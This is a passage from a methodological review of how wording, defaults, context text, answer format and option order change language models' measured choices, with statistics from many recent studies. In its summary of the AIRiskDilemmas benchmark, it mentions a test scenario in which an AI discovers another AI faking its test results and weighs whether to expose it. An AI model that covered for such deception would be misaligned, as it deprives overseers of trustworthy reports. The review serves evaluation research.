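| Under 50% | A | You survive | Not stated |
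| Under 50% | B | You die | You die |

The versions never contradict each other, but they state the same outcome in only two of the six cases. Most readers would fill the gaps in the same way, by assuming that A always keeps the voter alive and that B protects other people who choose B by helping them reach a majority. But the individual wording mentions no benefit from choosing B, and the majority wording includes no guarantee that A is safe. Some of the 64.5-point difference may therefore come from missing information. An experimenter could measure how much by adding the missing outcomes to both versions and running them again.

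The averages also combine different results across models. For the three Mistral models, the rate of choosing B rose from 0% under the individual wording to 100% under the majority wording. For the three DeepSeek models, it rose only from 25% to 35%, which is not a significant change. For the 14 Claude models, it rose from 0% to 71%, because every valid reply switched from A to B but 29% of replies to the majority wording were not valid.

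Wang and Zhang also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, where even a slight lean towards one option produces a large majority. The percentages therefore mostly reflect how many models lean each way and show little about how strongly each model leans.

### A value already filled in

Software often fills in a suggested value before anyone makes a choice. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tests how such defaults affect seven models in two four-player games. In the extraction game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, and each token pays less the more the group takes. In the contribution game, each player pays between 0 and 30 into a common fund, and everyone loses 90% of their private money if the fund doesn't reach 60.

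The researchers added a line such as "Your extraction this round: 18", followed by one of four sentences. They measured the "pull" of the default, which is the probability that the model chooses the filled-in value with the added text minus the probability without it. If a model extracts 18 with probability 0.10 without the added text and 0.80 with it, the pull is 0.70.

| Sentence after the filled-in value | Average pull, extraction | Average pull, contribution |
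|---|---|---|
| Neutral: the value is pre-selected, and you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Explicit: the value is pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Permission: "select whatever number you prefer" | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Instruction: "The system suggests" the value | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The permission sentence weakened the default's effect in both games, while the instruction sentence strengthened it only in the extraction game. For example, when the filled-in value was 18, Llama 3.3 70B extracted 18 with probability 0.99 after the neutral sentence and 0.00 after the permission sentence. An experimenter who tried only one of these two sentences would conclude either that Llama copies defaults or that it ignores them.

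Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording mattered more than which model they tested, but their averages don't clearly support this. In the extraction game, the average pull ranges from 0.42 to 0.70 across the four sentences and from 0.32 to 0.77 across the seven models. In the contribution game, it ranges from 0.15 to 0.43 across sentences and from 0.00 (Gemma 4 31B, which did not react to any of the sentences) to 0.63 across models. A safer conclusion is that the effect of a wording depends on the model and the game.

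Following a default may be reasonable. "The system suggests" could be advice from someone who knows more about the game, whereas a pre-selected value may be arbitrary, so the four sentences don't give quite the same information. But it is a mistake to read the resulting choice as the model's own. With 23 filled in, the models took on average 3.3 more tokens than without a default, which could look like greed. With 11 filled in, which is close to the best amount for the group, they took 5.5 fewer, which could look like concern for others. People in a matching experiment also moved towards both values, by 5.4 and 1.5 tokens.

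### Text that comes before the question

Text outside the question can have a similar effect. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked eight models to make 24 everyday decisions for organisations, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. In one, an arts centre can try a new way of folding greeting cards on 10 sets or use it on all 80. Before the question, some prompts included a report of either failures or reliable results at unrelated organisations, such as workshops and repair depots.

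Without a report, the models chose the less cautious option 43% of the time. A report of failures lowered this rate by 25 percentage points on average, and a report of reliable results raised it by 25. Claude Opus 4.7 chose that option 41% of the time without a report, 1% with a report of failures, and 83% with a report of reliable results. An experimenter would therefore describe Opus 4.7 as extremely cautious or fairly bold depending on which report her prompt happened to include.

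Zheng and colleagues argue that the reports give no reason to change the decision. This is debatable, because the report on failures of new procedures also mentions that incidents cost less where organisations started small, which is weak evidence for trying the method on 10 sets. Zheng and colleagues' product-selection tasks avoid this problem because each has only one correct answer. In one task, the model had to pick the cheapest charger that met a list of requirements, including an output of at least 65 watts. The correct choice cost 49 Australian dollars, because the 44-dollar alternative supplied only 60 watts.

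Across these tasks, five open-weight models chose the wrong product 9% of the time. The rate rose to 20% when the prompt included reviews that either praised the wrong product or criticised the right one for things like its packaging. Criticism of the wrong product made the models choose it 17 points more often, nearly the same increase as praise (19 points). The models seem to have favoured the product they had just read about, whatever the reviewer thought of it.

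The size of the effect also depended on details that most papers barely describe. When Zheng and colleagues moved the instruction to answer only with a letter from the question to the system prompt, or its equivalent, in the 24 decisions, the effect of the failure reports on the open-weight models shrank from about 20 points to 13. Without the instruction, it was about 9. Swapping the order of the options also changed the effects of both kinds of report. An experimenter who omitted the instruction and labelled the options A and B would have found an effect of 8.5 points with a confidence interval that includes zero, and might have concluded that such reports don't affect the models' choices.

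### Telling a frame from a paraphrase

Any change of wording might change some answers, so an experimenter needs to know how many would have changed anyway. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, measured this with plain paraphrases that carried no particular slant. They collected about 24,000 decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles, and used other models to reword them in three ways:

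- **Value-tinted narration** retells the scenario to bring out a particular value. A post with harmful ideology becomes a post that is unsafe for people, or a contested idea that raises an open debate.
- **Time slice** describes one option by its consequences in the coming days and the other by its consequences over months or years.
- **Vividness** describes one option as a concrete action. "Censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

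They slanted the first two kinds of rewording against the option the model had originally chosen, and made the option it had rejected more vivid. They counted how often the model's most common answer changed. The table shows their results averaged across three small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Rewording | Choices changed by the frame | Choices changed by a plain paraphrase |
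|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 41% | 20% |
| Time slice | 30% | 20% |
| Vividness | 13% | 15% |

Vivid language changed 13% of the models' decisions, no more than an ordinary paraphrase did (last column). Without that comparison, an experimenter would attribute these changes to the vivid language. About half of the changes under value-tinted narration might also have happened under any rewording.

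The frames with the largest effects are also the ones that least clearly preserve the facts. Calling a post "harmful ideology" judges it differently from calling it "a contested idea", and whether a consequence arrives this week or in several years is usually relevant to a decision. Hwang and colleagues had another model score each rewording from 1 to 5 for how well it kept the facts, and discarded those below 3. Value-tinted narration had the lowest average of the three, at 4.4. Some of the changed choices may therefore be reasonable responses to changed information.

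An experimenter can apply the same control to a single frame by writing several paraphrases of each version. Suppose she writes five paraphrases of the disease problem in terms of lives saved, and the model picks the sure option in 70%, 62%, 75%, 66% and 72% of replies. Five paraphrases in terms of deaths give 48%, 60%, 41%, 55% and 46%. The averages are 69% and 50%, a difference of 19 points with a standard error of about 4. If she had written only one paraphrase of each version, she could have found a difference as small as 2 points or as large as 34.

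### Longer reasoning

Letting a model think for longer before it answers may reduce framing effects. Psychologists often attribute these effects to quick, intuitive judgement, which slower deliberation can correct. To test this idea, Kraishan compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, using six biases, including framing, and five scenarios for each. The reasoning models were asked to use up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of thought.

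The reasoning models were no less biased. On a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores the direction of the shift, their average bias was 0.03 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.07. Bias did not reliably fall as the models thought for longer, but the length of their thinking rarely matched the token limit they were given. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 437 and 620 tokens, GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The test therefore provides little evidence about the effect of several thousand tokens of thought.

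Kraishan also tested whether a one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering would reduce anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number that happens to appear in the question. The instruction lowered the score on all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, compared with an overall anchoring score of 0.163, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Kraishan did not test the instruction on gain-loss framing, where it might not help, since restating "200 people will be saved" still presents the outcome as a gain.

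Other studies give conflicting results on how thinking changes the effect of wording. When Zheng and colleagues turned on thinking in Qwen3-32B, the effect of the positive reports grew from 31 to 55 percentage points. In all 48 of the reasoning traces they read, the model used the report to support an option, and in 25 it first acknowledged the limits of the evidence. In Wang and Zhang's vote, by contrast, the difference between the two wordings was 76 points for replies without visible thinking and 25 points for replies with it. That comparison was exploratory and did not compare the same models with and without thinking, so differences between models may explain some of the gap.

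A smaller difference between wordings doesn't always mean better decisions. The thinking replies in the vote favoured the safe option under both wordings, which would shrink the difference even if the models read the rules no more carefully. Zheng and colleagues found a similar problem when they told models to evaluate external information critically. The effect of the failure reports fell by 37%, but the models also became more cautious when there was no report. Experimenters should therefore publish the choice rate under each wording as well as the difference between them.

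### Training on stated costs

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained six small models to make the same decision however a prompt describes the stakes. They first asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, without mentioning any decision. They then described the costs of acting and of holding back. If acting unnecessarily costs c_FP and failing to act when needed costs c_FN, acting has the lower expected cost when the probability is at least

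$$p^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

In one example, unnecessary academic support costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000, so a model should offer support when it puts the probability of dropout above about 9%. At 30%, the expected cost is 70 with support and 300 without.

Yamin and colleagues wrote each decision in eight framings, including an insurance purchase, a bet, a trade and a ratio of losses, and kept the threshold the same in all of them. They trained each model to give its own earlier probability and the action that followed from it. To check whether the models had learned more than the phrasing, they left two framings out of each training run and tested the models on them. They report that training made the models' decisions substantially more coherent, and that in many cases the improvement carried over to new framings and subjects.

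This remedy works for decisions with stated costs, where the prompt supplies the criterion and only one action is correct. It teaches a model to apply given stakes consistently, which is not the same as having stable preferences of its own. In the disease problem, every option saves 200 people on average, so comparing expected lives saved gives a tie. The model's choice then depends on its attitude to risk, which the training doesn't address.

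Another part of the training may be more useful for open-ended questions. In some prompts, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text and taught the models to name the missing cost instead of choosing an action. A model trained this way might point out the gaps in Wang and Zhang's two wordings, but not if it had to answer A or B.

### Changing the model's internal state

Hwang and colleagues propose a method called VALIGN, which changes the numbers that a model computes while it reads a prompt. These numbers form a long list called a hidden state. The method begins with a system prompt that asks the model to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull and to let its core values guide it. Next, the researchers ask the model which values it uses to make decisions, and derive from its hidden state a direction w that stands for those values. They also compare hidden states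 for framed and unframed versions of the same decisions, and find the four directions v₁ to v₄ along which time and vividness change them most. When the model makes a new decision, the method replaces its hidden state h with

$$h' = h^* - \sum_{i=1}^{4} (h^* \cdot v_i)\,v_i, \qquad h^* = h + \alpha w$$

so it adds some of the value direction, in an amount set by α, and removes whatever lies along the other four.

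VALIGN reduced the share of choices that changed under the three kinds of framing from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen and from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral. Instructions to be objective, step-by-step reasoning and an earlier steering method all made the models less stable. VALIGN without the step that removes the four directions also made Llama less stable under time framing, which changed 46% of its choices, compared with 30% without any treatment.

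Before VALIGN was applied, neutral paraphrases changed about 20% of Llama's choices, a larger share than slanted rewordings changed afterward. VALIGN may therefore make answers steadier in general, as well as reducing the influence of framing. That would be a drawback if the model also stopped responding to changes in the facts, which the rate of changed choices under framing does not measure.

The method also requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers cannot apply it to closed models. Even where they can apply it, it can distort measurements of preferences. The system prompt gives the model its core values as a criterion, and the added direction pushes its hidden state towards what it reported about those values. The resulting choices come from an altered model and may not match what the original would choose under any wording.

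## Choosing the answer format: forced choice, neutral options or free text

Changing only the permitted replies to a question can change a model's answer. An early demonstration used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents pick one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts designed to make the model pick an option.

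Röttger and colleagues tried the test on ten models of the time, first without pressing them to choose an option. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answer to any proposition, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to only 76%. They read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them the model said it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides. Adding "You have to pick one of the four options" or a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job brought GPT-3.5 to at least 81% valid answers but had almost no effect on GPT-4.

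They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition, and had GPT-4 classify each post as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral 7B did the same with 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition, which suggests that the format pushed the answers one way. The multiple-choice options always ran from disagreement to agreement, so a tendency to choose later options could explain part of the shift.

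GPT-3.5 and Mistral answered more consistently in free text than in multiple choice. Across ten wordings of the multiple-choice question, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions and Mistral on 14. Across ten free-text prompts, the numbers fell to 13 and 10. Röttger and colleagues warn that this may only reflect a tendency to disagree in free text, since a model that disagrees with nearly everything will look consistent. Their free-text prompts also told the model to take a clear stance, so the content of the replies was still constrained.

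### What each format hides

A forced choice can hide differences between models. Suppose an experimenter asks three models whether a doctor should give a patient an honest answer or a kind one, and all three choose "honest". The first would choose it 95% of the time, while the second is close to indifferent and would choose it 52% of the time. The third would ask whether the patient wants to know, if the prompt allowed it. Repeating the question would separate the first model from the second, but it would not show that the third would have asked a question.

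Adding the options "equal preference" and "it depends" lets the second and third models answer more accurately. But the first model may also reply "it depends" if its developer trained it to avoid taking sides, and then its strong preference won't show up in the data. The experimenter may also get too few decisive answers to rank anything.

Free text keeps the third model's question but needs a judge, usually another model, to sort the replies into categories. Röttger and colleagues labelled 200 replies by hand, and their GPT-4 judge matched the human labels on 99% of Mistral's replies and all of GPT-3.5's. The models had been told to take a side, which made their replies easy to classify. A reply that recommends honesty "unless the patient is frightened" is harder to classify, and any label the judge gives it will omit the condition.

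### Positions and labels

In a forced choice, a model may favour an option because it comes first or because its label is "A". Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured this on 25 questions from the US census bureau's American Community Survey. They gave 43 models every order of the options (or a large sample of orders) and defined a model's A-bias as

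$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{"A"}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

where k is the number of options. A model that picks "A" in 70% of two-option questions, averaged over both orders, has an A-bias of 0.2. All 43 models had a substantial bias, and the smaller ones had the strongest. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women, or the opposite. These models are old, but the problem persists. Among the runs in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), in which models choose between two texts, the rate of picking the first text ranges from 11% to 92%.

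Counterbalancing means asking each question with the options in both orders. To see what it does, suppose that a model's lean towards option X adds 0.4 to the difference between the two logits, and that being listed first adds a further amount b to an option's logit. The model then picks X with probability

$$P(X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.4 \pm b)}}$$

with a plus when X comes first and a minus when it comes second.

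| Model | X listed first | X listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans to X, no position bias (b = 0) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Same lean, moderate bias (b = 1) | 80% | 35% | 58% |
| Same lean, strong bias (b = 4) | 99% | 3% | 51% |
| No lean, no bias | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, an experimenter who always listed X first would report a strong preference for X, and one who always listed it second would report a preference for the other option. Averaging the two orders gives close to the right answer. In the third row, averaging removes the bias but also most of the preference. The experimenter can recover the preference by taking the midpoint of the two logits, as with the opposing honesty and kindness instructions. For the second row the midpoint is 0.38, or about 60%. For the third row, 20 calls per order are too few for this method, because the model will probably pick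 X all 20 times in one order, and a rate of 100% has no finite logit. The experimenter then needs the model's probabilities or many more calls.

This shrinkage also occurs in real data. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the items where it made the same choice in both orders. Position decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own descriptions.

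In the extreme case of position bias, a model always picks the same slot, so averaging over the two orders makes it look indifferent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) calls this a position lock and leaves DeepSeek out of one comparison because of it. In the paper's illustrative test of aesthetic choices, Claude Opus shows almost no preference, but the results don't distinguish indifference from a position lock.

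Averaging over models can also hide a bias. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gives 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten options each, and rotates the options so that each appears equally often in every position. It reports negligible position bias in the pooled choices of all 17 models, but a preference for early options in some models could cancel out a preference for late options in others.

Position bias matters most when the options are nearly tied, as in Buchanan and Foster's investment choices. A forced choice is therefore least reliable when "equal preference" would be the most accurate reply, and it doesn't let the model give that reply.

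Swapping the order of the options doesn't separate the effect of position from that of the label, because the first option usually keeps the label "A". *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 study by Chujie Zheng and colleagues, which found that labels mattered more than positions. Removing the labels cut the unevenness of GPT-3.5's choices on a knowledge test from 5.5 to 1.0. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* addresses both position and label effects by showing each pair in both orders equally often and drawing the label letters at random. According to work reviewed in *GYROval*, telling a model that the options are in random order does not remove the bias.

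Counterbalancing takes fairly few prompts. Four options have 24 possible orders, but rotating them through four prompts puts each option in each position once. Counterbalancing is also a better use of a fixed budget than repeating one order. In one experiment that Didenko and colleagues cite, GPT-4 compared pairs of answers and agreed with human raters 62.5% of the time when the researchers spent the budget on both orders, and 60.9% when they spent it on repeats of one order.

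Didenko and colleagues' benchmark shows the risk of keeping answer options in a fixed order. It measures cultural values with 224 binary scenarios, and the main run used a fixed order after a pilot found no substantial order effect. The second option was the answer that raises the score in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify that answer automatically. A model's slight tendency to choose the second option would therefore look like a cultural value. The researchers plan to rerun part of the benchmark in both orders. For questions without a correct answer, they recommend checking whether each position gets half the choices across both orders, and how often a model's choice changes when the options swap places.

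Neutral options need rotating as well. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that the model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first and about 95.3% in the other two positions. Although these rates are close, the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of items when only the position changed.

### Neutral answers and the gap between stated and revealed values

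The answer format can determine whether a model seems to act on the values it claims. Comparing a model's claims with its choices requires a set of decisions in which values conflict. For *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a set, AIRiskDilemmas, from 1,040 short yes-or-no questions about risky behaviour by AI systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each question into ten detailed dilemmas, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of them. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking its test results, but exposing it would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

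Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values that support each action and sorted them into 16 classes, which the researchers took from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published principles for their models. Human raters checked 150 of the dilemmas and rated how well the values matched the actions at 4.25 out of 5 on average. When a model picks an action, the choice counts as a win for each value behind it over each value behind the other action. An Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, turns these wins into a ranking. One choice often credits several values, so a value can rise in the ranking because it tends to appear beside a more important one.

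Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, using all 240 ordered pairs in five wordings, or 1,200 questions. Both models put privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. The researchers compared each model's two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. GPT-4o scored −0.12 and Claude −0.32. With 16 values, unrelated rankings often produce correlations between −0.5 and 0.5, so these scores show that the rankings did not match, and don't show that they were opposed.

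Both parts of that test were forced choices. Mahajan and colleagues repeated it with 24 models at temperature 0 and allowed neutral answers in one or both parts. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify each reply as a choice of one of the two options, as "equal" or as "depends". They ranked stated values by each value's share of wins, leaving out neutral answers. When neutral answers were allowed, the models gave them to between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract questions. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly picked an action, while the Mistral 3 8B models gave neutral answers nearly every time.

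| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Forced | Clearly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

By the formula, a correlation of 0.2 means a value's two ranks typically differ by about six places, and 0.7 means they differ by between three and four. Only the second combination showed a link with ability. Among 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results, more capable models had more closely matching rankings (ρ = 0.58). An experimenter could therefore report that advanced models act on their stated values or that they don't, depending on which replies she allowed.

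### What happens when neutral answers are thrown out

Mahajan and colleagues explain the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 as the removal of noise. A forced model has to answer even when it has no view, and these arbitrary answers add noise to its ranking. But the rise could also be a selection effect. Suppose a model is asked to choose between truthfulness and care ten times, says "it depends" seven times and picks truthfulness three times. Once the neutral answers are removed, truthfulness has won 100% of the comparisons, whereas it might have won 60% under forced choice.

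The remaining comparisons can also distort the ranking of the values. If a model gives a decisive answer about creativity only when the alternative is adaptability, and always prefers creativity, then creativity has a 100% win rate against a single opponent. It would rank above a value that won 80% of its comparisons against all 15 others.

The amount of data left also depends on the neutrality rate. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 abstract questions, so a model with a neutrality rate of 48.2% gives a decisive answer to about 78 of them. A model with a rate of 98% does so for only about three. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models from the comparison only if their rate was above 99%.

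Discarding neutral answers probably did not create all of the agreement, since discarding answers at random makes a ranking noisier and would normally lower the correlation. But the result supports only the claim that a model which takes a side between two values in the abstract tends to favour the same one in dilemmas. It provides little evidence about the pairs on which the model took no side, which are at least 48% of the total for every model. The wording of the questions may also explain part of the rise. The forced test reproduced Chiu and colleagues' procedure, which asked, for example, "Which is more important to uphold?", while the expanded templates describe the values as being in conflict and ask for a general priority.

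An experimenter can check for selection by reanalyzing only the forced answers to pairs that the model decided under the expanded format. If the correlation on those pairs is already 0.7, the improvement comes from dropping the other pairs, not from more accurate answers. She should also delete the same number of forced answers at random, several times, to measure the effect of losing data alone.

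The collapse in the last row of the table may have occurred because the models have no steady priorities in the dilemmas, or because too few decisive answers remained to reveal them. Splitting the dilemmas into two random halves and ranking the values in each would help explain it. If the two rankings barely match, a comparison with any other ranking was bound to fail.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by steering each model with its own stated ranking, placed in the system prompt. This should have raised the correlation. It rose modestly for a few models, such as Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but fell for many others, including every Claude model. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that steering improved alignment with a target ranking by about 23% with three values and 4% with six.

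The researchers conclude that a list in the prompt often can't override a model's existing tendencies and may interfere with its decisions. The scoring may also contribute. Even if a model followed the list perfectly, every value behind its chosen action would get a win, including low-ranked ones that appeared beside the top value, so its Elo ranking would not match the list exactly. Measuring how often the model chose the action that the list required would test more directly whether it followed the instruction.

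### The case for forcing an answer

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* that experimenters should keep forcing models to choose, even though models are often neutral. They wrote 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice on two courses of action, such as whether to admit to a worried team that one is also afraid of layoffs. The 25 models replied in their own words, but the prompt limited them to two sentences and told them to recommend exactly one action. Without these rules, most models frequently said that both options were possible.

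They argue that a hedging model often still has an inclination, which a user can bring out by insisting on a clear answer, so a forced choice measures something that happens in real use. Their results give some support to the claim that hedging models have an inclination. They sampled 20 replies per scenario at temperature 1, and even where human raters were evenly divided, a model's replies favoured the same action more than 90% of the time on average. Twenty flips of a fair coin would give an average majority of about 59%. A neutral reply therefore does not show that a model is indifferent, because the model may have a strong lean that appears only when the prompt demands an answer.

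Some of that steadiness may come from the prompt, though. Each scenario mentions its two actions in a fixed order, so a habit of recommending the first or the last would also produce unanimous replies. The constraint also leaves the model little room to give the kind of advice a careful adviser would. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking without asking whether the ticket was refundable, while all ten human raters preferred to wait.

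Some replies are still unusable when the model is forced to choose. In 4% of replies, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could not tell which action the model had recommended. The human raters chose their neutral option in only 7% of their answers, far less often than the models hedged when allowed to. But the tasks differed, since the raters picked the better action from a list and the models wrote advice to a user.

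### Short answers and long ones

A long reply can express several values at once, and these may differ from the values the same model favours in short answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2026) compares the two formats in five families of small models, each before and after training to follow instructions and human preferences. In the short format, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and the researchers used those choices to estimate its preference for each of 301 values. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemma, starting with those based on the values it preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument. A value that first appeared in the second of ten arguments got a position of 0.2, and a lower average position meant a stronger preference.

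Preferences measured from short answers correlated only weakly with those measured from long answers. Training modestly improved the match for most models. The long answers also agreed poorly with each other, since rankings based on five arguments differed from those based on 10 or 20. Nair and Wang conclude that short-answer tests do not capture how models express values in practice.

The experiment changes more than the reply's length, though, because it scores the model's choice in the short format and the order in which the model presents reasons in the long one. A writer may open with the most familiar argument and save the decisive one for the end, and a model trained on human writing may do the same even when told to put its preferred values first. A cleaner test would have the model end its long answer with a recommendation and let a judge record that choice, so that both lengths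 give the same kind of evidence. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

### Which way does forced choice distort?

Researchers disagree about whether closed questions make models' preferences look stronger or weaker than they are. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that answers came close to an even split once they averaged over the order of the options, at least for models without instruction training. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural differences in models' answers became stronger when the models no longer had to choose from a list. Both findings are consistent with closed questions making preferences look weaker, although a review by Didenko and colleagues takes them as evidence for opposite distortions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test free text, so their result alone can't show what the closed format changed.

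However, a forced choice can make a model look more decided than it is. CDEval, an earlier benchmark, checked six free-text answers from GPT-4 and found that five favoured neither side. Mahajan and colleagues' neutrality rates also support this, but Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers across the two formats. The format may also change which values a model favours, not just how strongly it favours them. Liu and colleagues saw models move from protective values towards personal ones in open-ended tests.

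Much of this disagreement could arise because two distortions work in opposite directions. Removing the neutral option pushes answers away from the middle, while averaging over both option orders pulls them back towards it if the model has a strong position bias. The net effect depends on which distortion is larger, which varies between models and questions. Forced choice may therefore inflate measured preferences in some cases and deflate them in others. For a given model, an experimenter can measure the first distortion by adding neutral options and the second by comparing the two orders.

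### Choosing a format

The right format depends on the claim being tested. A forced choice, with the options shown in both orders, is enough to test whether a model can follow a stated criterion, because a neutral reply would count as an error. Predicting the advice users will read requires free text with no instruction to pick a side, and the judge needs a category for replies that don't pick one. Claims about what a model prefers are harder to support, so the same questions are worth asking in two formats.

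| Expanded choice | Forced choice, in both orders | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Picks X | Picks X in both orders | A lean towards X |
| Neutral | Picks X in both orders | A lean that appears only when the prompt demands an answer |
| Neutral | Splits about evenly within each order | Close to indifference |
| Neutral | Picks the same slot in both orders | A position lock, which hides any lean |
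| Picks X | Picks Y in both orders | The format decides; report both results |

The second row is the most likely to cause disputes. An experimenter studying how a model answers an insistent user can count the forced result as a preference for X. One who wants to know whether the model ranks X above Y without pressure should report the neutral answers first and treat the forced result as conditional on the pressure.

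When the experimenter compares two rankings, she should try every combination of formats, as Mahajan and colleagues did, and publish the number of decisive answers behind each value. Refusals and invalid replies vary with the format, so she should publish those for each format too. For free text, she should read at least 100 of the judge's decisions herself. Taubenfeld and colleagues found no errors in a sample of that size, but the true error rate could still be up to about 3%. An error rate of 3% is small compared with a 40-point preference, but it could account for most of a 4-point difference between two models if the judge misreads one model's style more often than the other's.

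## Working out which decision rule a model followed

An experimenter may know that a model chooses one job offer over another in 80% of replies without knowing why. The model may have weighed everything in the two descriptions or relied on a single line. To predict its choice between two new offers, she needs to know the rule it followed.

Psychologists have long studied such rules in people. Many are decision heuristics, which ignore some of the available information. Gerd Gigerenzer argued that people rely on them because each suits a particular kind of situation. An experimenter can't watch a model apply a rule, but she can work out which pairs of options would lead to different choices under different rules, and then ask the model to choose between the options in those pairs.

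### Three rules and the pairs that separate them

Suppose each job offer has three attributes: pay, hours and commute. The chooser gives pay a weight of 0.40, hours 0.35 and commute 0.25. Any of these rules could turn a comparison of two offers into a choice:

- **Take-the-best** starts with the most valid attribute and moves to the next only if the offers tie. The first attribute on which they differ decides the choice. Validity means how often an attribute points to the better option when the options differ on it. A question about preferences has no correct answer, so here the order follows the weights.
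- **Tallying** counts the attributes in favour of each offer and picks the offer with more of them.
- **The weighted sum** adds up the weights of the attributes in favour of each offer and picks the offer with the larger total.

| X is better on | Y is better on | Take-the-best | Tallying | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Hours and commute | X | Y (2 to 1) | Y (0.60 to 0.40) |
| Pay | Hours | X | Tie | X (0.40 to 0.35) |
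| Pay | Commute | X | Tie | X (0.40 to 0.25) |
| Pay and hours | Commute | X | X | X |

The top two rows together identify the rule. A model that picks X both times fits take-the-best. If it picks Y and then X, it fits the weighted sum, and if it picks Y and then splits evenly between the two, it fits tallying. The bottom row can't separate the rules because all three lead to X, but it is a useful check, since a model that picks Y there may have misread the offers.

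Real choices are noisier than this table. A common assumption is that the probability of choosing X rises smoothly with its lead in the weighted sum:

$$P(X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k \cdot \text{lead}}}$$

Here k measures how consistently the chooser follows the rule. With k = 10, a weighted-sum chooser picks X in 12% of replies when Y has better hours and a better commute, 62% when Y has only better hours, and 82% when Y has only a better commute. A tallying chooser picks X half the time in the last two cases. An experimenter needs about 130 replies to have an 80% chance of telling 62% from 50%, but only about 20 to have the same chance of telling 82% from 50%, so testing pay against commute is the better choice.

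Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, automated this search for informative pairs. In their system, language-model agents propose rules for how people choose, design pairs for which two rules predict different choices, and revise the rule that predicts the answers less well. They first tested it on choices simulated from a known rule. Another language model rated how closely the recovered rules matched the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.70 without noise and 0.53 when each choice had a 75% chance of being replaced by a coin flip. At high noise, the system could end up proposing that the choices were random.

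### Estimating weights from choices

The experimenter usually doesn't know the weights in advance and has to estimate them. The standard method is logistic regression, which predicts a choice between two options from several inputs:

$$\ln\frac{P(X)}{P(Y)} = \beta_0 + \beta_{pay}\,d_{pay} + \beta_{hours}\,d_{hours} + \beta_{com}\,d_{com}$$

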